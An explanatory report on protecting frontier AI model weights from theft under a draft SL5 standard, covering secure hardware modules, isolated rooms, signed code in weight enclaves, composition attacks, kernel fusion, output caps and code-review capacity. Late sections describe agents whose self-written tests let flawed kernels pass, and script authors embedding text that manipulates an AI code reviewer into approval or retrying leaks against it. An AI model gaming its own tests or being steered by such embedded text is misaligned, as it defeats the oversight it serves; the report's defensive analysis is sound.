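Gekker and colleagues developed the idea further in July 2026 under the name "secure weight module". Experts ranked it eighth in importance among AI security priorities. The module would do all the model's calculations inside a tamper-resistant case, with no operating system or other general-purpose software for an attacker to exploit. One proposed chip would keep the weights in memory that can be written only once, separate from the inputs and outputs. Fixed connections would let the chip use the weights in calculations but give them no path out.

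The same paper identifies an interface that resists extraction as a key research need. Ideas include returning only the most likely tokens, adding carefully measured noise and watching for suspicious patterns of queries. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a key-storage device could safely offer, but no comparable work exists for AI. Firms estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Even with a finished module, someone could train another model to imitate the original from its answers.

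Hardware also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a permitted operation turns out to leak, a company can withdraw it from a software interface the same day, but it may have to replace a chip that has the operation built in. RAND suggests using reconfigurable chips, with permanent circuits only for especially stable interfaces. Interfaces for customer service and standard evaluations are much more stable than those for interpretability, where researchers want new operations every week. For research that needs direct access to the weights, including some interpretability work, RAND expects companies to use a completely isolated network.

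## Reviewed code in isolated enclaves

A developer can let researchers work directly with the weights if it controls the room they work in or the code they bring. RAND's "interface alternative C" calls for controlling only the room, while the draft SL5 Standard, which Thiergart's industry group published in March 2026, covers both. The choice matters most to interpretability researchers, who most need to change their code as they go.

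### A room that no storage device may leave

Under alternative C, engineers may run any code on the weights and produce unlimited output. The computer or network they use has no outside connection, its USB ports and Bluetooth are disabled, and security checks stop people from carrying electronic devices into or out of the room. A researcher could load the model, look at layer 61 and rewrite her program every few minutes, as she does now. RAND calls the approach promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but more expensive and harder to scale than the other two interfaces.

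The protection depends on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper, which is a safe assumption for weights. A printed page holds about 3,000 characters, or 1,500 bytes if each byte takes two characters, so the 62.5 GB copy from the earlier examples would fill about 42 million pages. The security checks are the weaker part of the protection, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. RAND expects it may become harder to be sure that nobody is carrying some kind of digital technology.

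Legitimate results have to leave by the same slow routes. A researcher can write down that layer 40 behaves oddly, or print a 16-kilobyte probe on 11 pages and have someone retype it. A 32 GB sparse autoencoder is too large to move this way, so it has to stay in the room, along with any work that depends on it.

The room also needs its own accelerators, because a link to the ordinary cluster would end the isolation. A few machines are enough to run a large model for interpretability work, but research on training methods may need thousands of accelerators, so the room would have to be a data centre. Researchers may not want to work at such a site. Thiergart said in 2025 that it would be extremely hard to move all the frontier engineers to the desert, next to the machines, because none of them want to go.

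RAND's limit of 50 people on such a network applies at SL3. By SL5, nobody may use the system alone, staff inspect every device about once a week, and several people must approve anything that leaves, including paper. At most 50 GB a month may leave in total, on storage media that hold no more than a hundredth of the weights.

### Who wrote the draft SL5 Standard

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a project of a US non-profit. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project aims to let US developers turn on SL5 protection within three to six months of deciding to. The March draft focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and targets 2028 or 2029.

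Thiergart and colleagues thank a long list of contributors, including OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, a former head of security at Google DeepMind, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. They note that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in the document. The list is good evidence that people who run security at the leading developers helped with the draft, but it doesn't show that any developer intends to build what the document describes.

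Thiergart and colleagues updated a web edition on 4 June 2026. It has 43 controls and is still version 0.1. It includes the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*, whose rules on weight enclaves are the same as in March.

### Two networks, one inside the other

The draft is mainly for a developer whose AI systems are close to doing AI research on their own. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so their design does not provide for customer access. The whole SL5 network is cut off from the internet. It can include several data centres and offices, for example in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links.

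Inside this network are the weight enclaves, which hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to them. The draft lists training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability as work that belongs there. Four rules apply to an enclave:

- Each enclave is in a single building and has no direct network link to any other enclave.
- Only approved software may run, and all of it must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature first.
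- Nobody may use an interactive coding environment.
- Hardware limits how fast data can leave.

To sign a program, an authorised person or system combines the program's fingerprint with a secret key. Before running any code, including small routines that multiply tables of numbers or copy memory, the accelerator checks the signature and rejects code that has changed since it was signed. The protection a signature gives, like that of an attested fingerprint, depends on how well the code was reviewed.

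A count of the people with effective access to the weights in an enclave should start with those who can sign code without a colleague's agreement. The draft calls for two people to authorise sensitive operations on protected models, including at least one weight custodian with the highest of five clearance levels. However, it lets each developer define which operations are sensitive.

The wider network, which also runs less dangerous models, has looser rules on code. People and AI models can run experiments there that have not passed full human review, in confined environments with few privileges. The separation makes sense because most new code is wrong the first time, and finding the errors is much less risky on a model that nobody would try hard to steal.

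Both networks have strict physical rules. Everyone who uses the SL5 network must do so from a "Red Zone", which has no windows, wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Only people with the highest clearance may be there without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. Taken literally, these rules would require an ordinary researcher to have a weight custodian beside her all day, even while she tested code on a weak model. The developer would need either to give nearly all its research staff the highest clearance or to provide a great many escorts. Thiergart and colleagues may not intend this, and a later version could fix it with a separate rule for offices.

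### One experiment under these rules

Suppose an interpretability researcher wants to know whether a protected model can distinguish a safety test from real use, and in which layer the difference first appears. She plans to train one probe for each of 100 layers. The table shows how the draft's rules apply to her work.

| Step | Where | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program and try it on a weaker model | Wider network | Screening of any library or data from outside |
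| Have the program tested and signed | Before entry to the enclave | The queue for review, then questions and corrections |
| Start the job on the protected model | Weight enclave | A second person's approval, if the developer requires it |
| Record activations and train the probes | Weight enclave | Any fault that did not appear on the weaker model |
| Send out the results | Capped connection | Very little, if she needs only scores |
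| Change the program in response | Wider network | Another round of testing and signing |

The output limit hardly affects her. Her scores take up very little data, and she could export all 100 probes, 1.6 MB in total, in four hours at RAND's example rate of 400 KB an hour.

A fault inside the enclave is harder to diagnose. On an ordinary cluster, a programmer would stop the program and look at the values in memory. The ban on interactive coding rules this out, and confidential computing may block it as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the protected environment disables breakpoints and traces, which programmers use to pause a program and follow what it does. She would have to guess what went wrong, add lines that report the relevant values, and get the new version signed.

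She loses most time after the experiment succeeds. If the probes show a jump at layer 40, she will want to alter some activations there and see whether the model's behaviour changes, and the answer will probably suggest something else to try. The time for the whole investigation is

total time = number of rounds × (wait for approval + running time)

Without review, she finishes 12 ten-minute rounds in two hours. If each approval takes four hours, she needs 50 hours, or just over six working days. At SL4, RAND wants at least 24 hours between proposing and submitting a change to the code that controls access to the weights, so that several people have a chance to block it. If every round had that delay, her work would take about 12 days. Thiergart and colleagues give no target for how long testing and signing should take, though it may be the most important number in the design for this kind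 of research.

She can save some of the time by planning ahead. A single program could train the probes, pick the five layers with the largest jumps and try ten sizes of alteration in each. If that reduced 12 rounds to three, with a four-hour wait for each, she would spend a day and a half waiting. The reviewers would then have to approve everything the program can do under any of its settings, which takes longer and is easier to get wrong. She would also miss anything she had not thought to look for.

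### Why approving each operation is not enough

A model's calculation consists of many small operations, which an ordinary computer, the host, queues and the accelerator carries out. Suppose the reviewers have approved one operation that copies a block of memory and another that returns a block of finished results, both of which any evaluation needs. If an attacker controls the host and can add a copy at the wrong moment, the returned block may hold weights instead of scores, even though each operation has a valid signature and does exactly what the reviewers approved.

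Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. The certified functions of a restricted job interface have a similar weakness, since a user can combine harmless answers. In a composition attack, though, the attacker rearranges the steps of a program that somebody else wrote. The draft suggests two remedies.

#### Checking the sequence

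An accelerator can block everything except an approved list of operations in an approved order. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes a research design of this kind for Huawei's accelerators and assumes that the host is entirely hostile. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting them. It also checks the full list of operations, and the code for each one, before the model starts. Adding an operation to copy the weights would change the list, so the check would fail.

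This barely reduces speed. Dhar and colleagues modified the firmware of a real accelerator and measured a slowdown of 0.028 per cent, excluding a one-time set-up, for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. But the largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters, about a two-hundredth the size of Kimi K3, and they measured inference, which repeats nearly the same operations for every token.

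Research code is less predictable. PyTorch can prepare a complete list of operations before it starts, or it can send each operation to the accelerator as the program reaches it. Researchers often prefer the second way because they can look at one result before deciding on the next step, but it leaves no complete list to check in advance. A training program may also branch, for example by skipping an update when it finds invalid numbers, so the approved list would have to cover every branch.

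Nor does the check stop an insider whose leaking program the reviewers approved by mistake, because the sequence would be exactly the approved one.

#### Fusing the operations

The other remedy is to merge many operations into one large one, so that the host can't insert anything between them. Programmers call an operation on an accelerator a kernel, and they call merging several kernels fusing. Reviewers would have to verify that each fused kernel can't leak weights, either alone or together with the others. Thiergart and colleagues point out that a developer could do this without waiting for chip makers, but that it would make the software more complicated.

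Engineers already fuse kernels to make models faster. *ForgeMegakernel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard software starts between 280 and 448 kernels for each token a model generates. A "megakernel" does all that work in one kernel. Experts used to write each megakernel by hand for a particular model, and adapting one to another model took a specialist weeks. Automation is changing this quickly. *MPK* (2025) describes a compiler that converts a model's program into a megakernel automatically. *AutoMegaKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) presents a tool that does the same for Llama-family models, with AI agents improving the result unattended.

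Li and colleagues had AI agents write 14 megakernels for eight models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. The megakernels ran on average 1.21 times as fast as SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Fusing a model's kernels therefore doesn't have to slow it down, and the weeks of expert labour this has required are becoming less of an obstacle. But these megakernels only generate text, and Li and colleagues tested them for speed and accuracy, not for leaks.

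Fusing hides the values the researcher wants to study, because values that pass between operations stay inside the kernel, where outside software can't see them. She would need a special kernel to return the activations of layer 40 and perhaps another to alter them, and each would need its own review. Fusing is therefore much better suited to a service that repeats the same calculation than to interpretability research.

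### What the draft leaves open

In their appendix, Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether sequence checks and fused kernels are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability, which is all the work the enclaves are for. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still listed it in June. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether accelerators that meet the requirements will be available in time. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on protections in the host's processor to isolate their memory and verify code, whereas the draft requires the accelerator to do both itself. Chip makers need years to add such features, so developers would have to ask for them well in advance.

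Thiergart and colleagues' draft doesn't set the output limit either. The limit should depend on the model's size and on how long a theft would have to take to be useless. RAND's examples show how unsettled the figure is. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting output to 5 per cent of the weights' size per year, which is 50 GB for a 1 TB model. At SL5, its isolated network may release 50 GB every month. For a 1 TB model, that is twelve times the SL4 limit at a supposedly more secure level, although several people have to approve each release.

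It is also uncertain whether a developer could still train one model across several sites. The enclaves may not connect to each other, so couriers have to carry anything over the output limit on encrypted drives. Training normally combines the gradients from every machine at each step. For a model the size of Kimi K3, one set of gradients at 16 bits takes up 5.6 TB. A run of 500,000 steps would take nearly 1,400 years if each step had to wait a day for a courier.

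Each site would instead have to train alone for long periods and occasionally merge its results with the others. Thiergart and colleagues mention reinforcement learning with one exchange of drives a day as a speculative possibility. They also ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough. If the links are not safe enough, a developer might have to fit its largest training runs into one building or give up on SL5 for training.

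### Whether review can keep pace

Nobody has published a measurement of how much research code a team can review for hidden leaks, but the amount of code to review is easier to estimate. At the earlier rate of eight scripts a day per researcher and half an hour per review, the hypothetical laboratory's 250 researchers would submit 2,000 scripts a day and occupy 125 full-time reviewers. That is more than the roughly 100 people that RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for to handle all security work.

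The wider network makes code review much more manageable. If researchers get their methods working on weaker models and submit only one version in ten, 13 reviewers can keep up. Most of the code for training runs, inference and standard evaluations changes slowly, so people could review it properly. The underlying libraries would take more work at the start. RAND thinks developers would need a very significant effort to secure popular machine-learning software or build a replacement, but they would not have to repeat all of it for every experiment.

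AI-written code could undo this gain. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* cites 2025 statements by Google and Microsoft that AI wrote as much as 30 per cent of their code, a share that the leading AI developers have since passed. If agents let each researcher submit ten times as many finished scripts, the laboratory would need 125 reviewers again. The draft keeps the agents' unreviewed experiments out of the enclaves, which helps only as long as those experiments don't need the protected weights.

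AI could also review the code, and it would be fast enough, but the evidence on its reliability is mixed. Li and colleagues asked agents to write megakernels and guarantee that they were correct. Each agent wrote its own tests, and its kernel passed them. Models running on these kernels scored 1.5 to 5 percentage points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than they did with standard software. Checking only the final output also let flawed kernels through.

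Li and colleagues got much better results when the agents no longer controlled the tests. A separate program calculated the values expected inside the kernel and compared them with the actual ones, and a second agent audited each version that passed. The 14 finished kernels were about as accurate as the standard software. This suggests that an AI reviewer should not depend on tests or explanations from whoever wrote the code. The results are weaker evidence about catching theft, because the flaws were honest mistakes and the program had correct answers to check against. A new interpretability script has no such answers, and its author may be trying to deceive the reviewer.

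A script's author could also attack the reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues warn that code can contain text that manipulates an AI model into approving it, and they consider the best available defences inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Even without such tricks, modest error rates would help a thief. Suppose an AI reviewer stops 90 per cent of scripts that would leak weights and wrongly stops 1 per cent of legitimate ones. With 2,000 scripts a day, it would stop 20 legitimate ones, so a thief whose script was stopped could plausibly call it a mistake. If the thief could try ten times, and the reviewer's errors were independent, the thief would have a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one script through.

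The enclave doesn't need perfect review, however, because the output limit still applies to code that gets through. Under RAND's 1 per cent ceiling, the leaking program would have to run unnoticed for about six years to send out the 62.5 GB copy. Signing also leaves an exact record of every program that ran, which ordinary access logs lack. A thief can't remove a script from that record, and the security team can re-examine old programs when it has a better reviewing model. Fast AI review, with people checking a sample, is therefore reasonable, but only if the output limit is strict.

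That arrangement could be fast enough for most fine-tuning and evaluation, and for interpretability experiments that vary a known method. Exploratory work would still suffer, since even a one-minute review doesn't let a researcher pause a running program and inspect it. A small isolated room like RAND's suits that work better. A developer aiming for SL3 could give the researcher such a room and move her programs to an enclave once they no longer changed much. The draft SL5 Standard would rule out the room, because it requires all direct work on protected weights to take place in an enclave, where nobody may code interactively.
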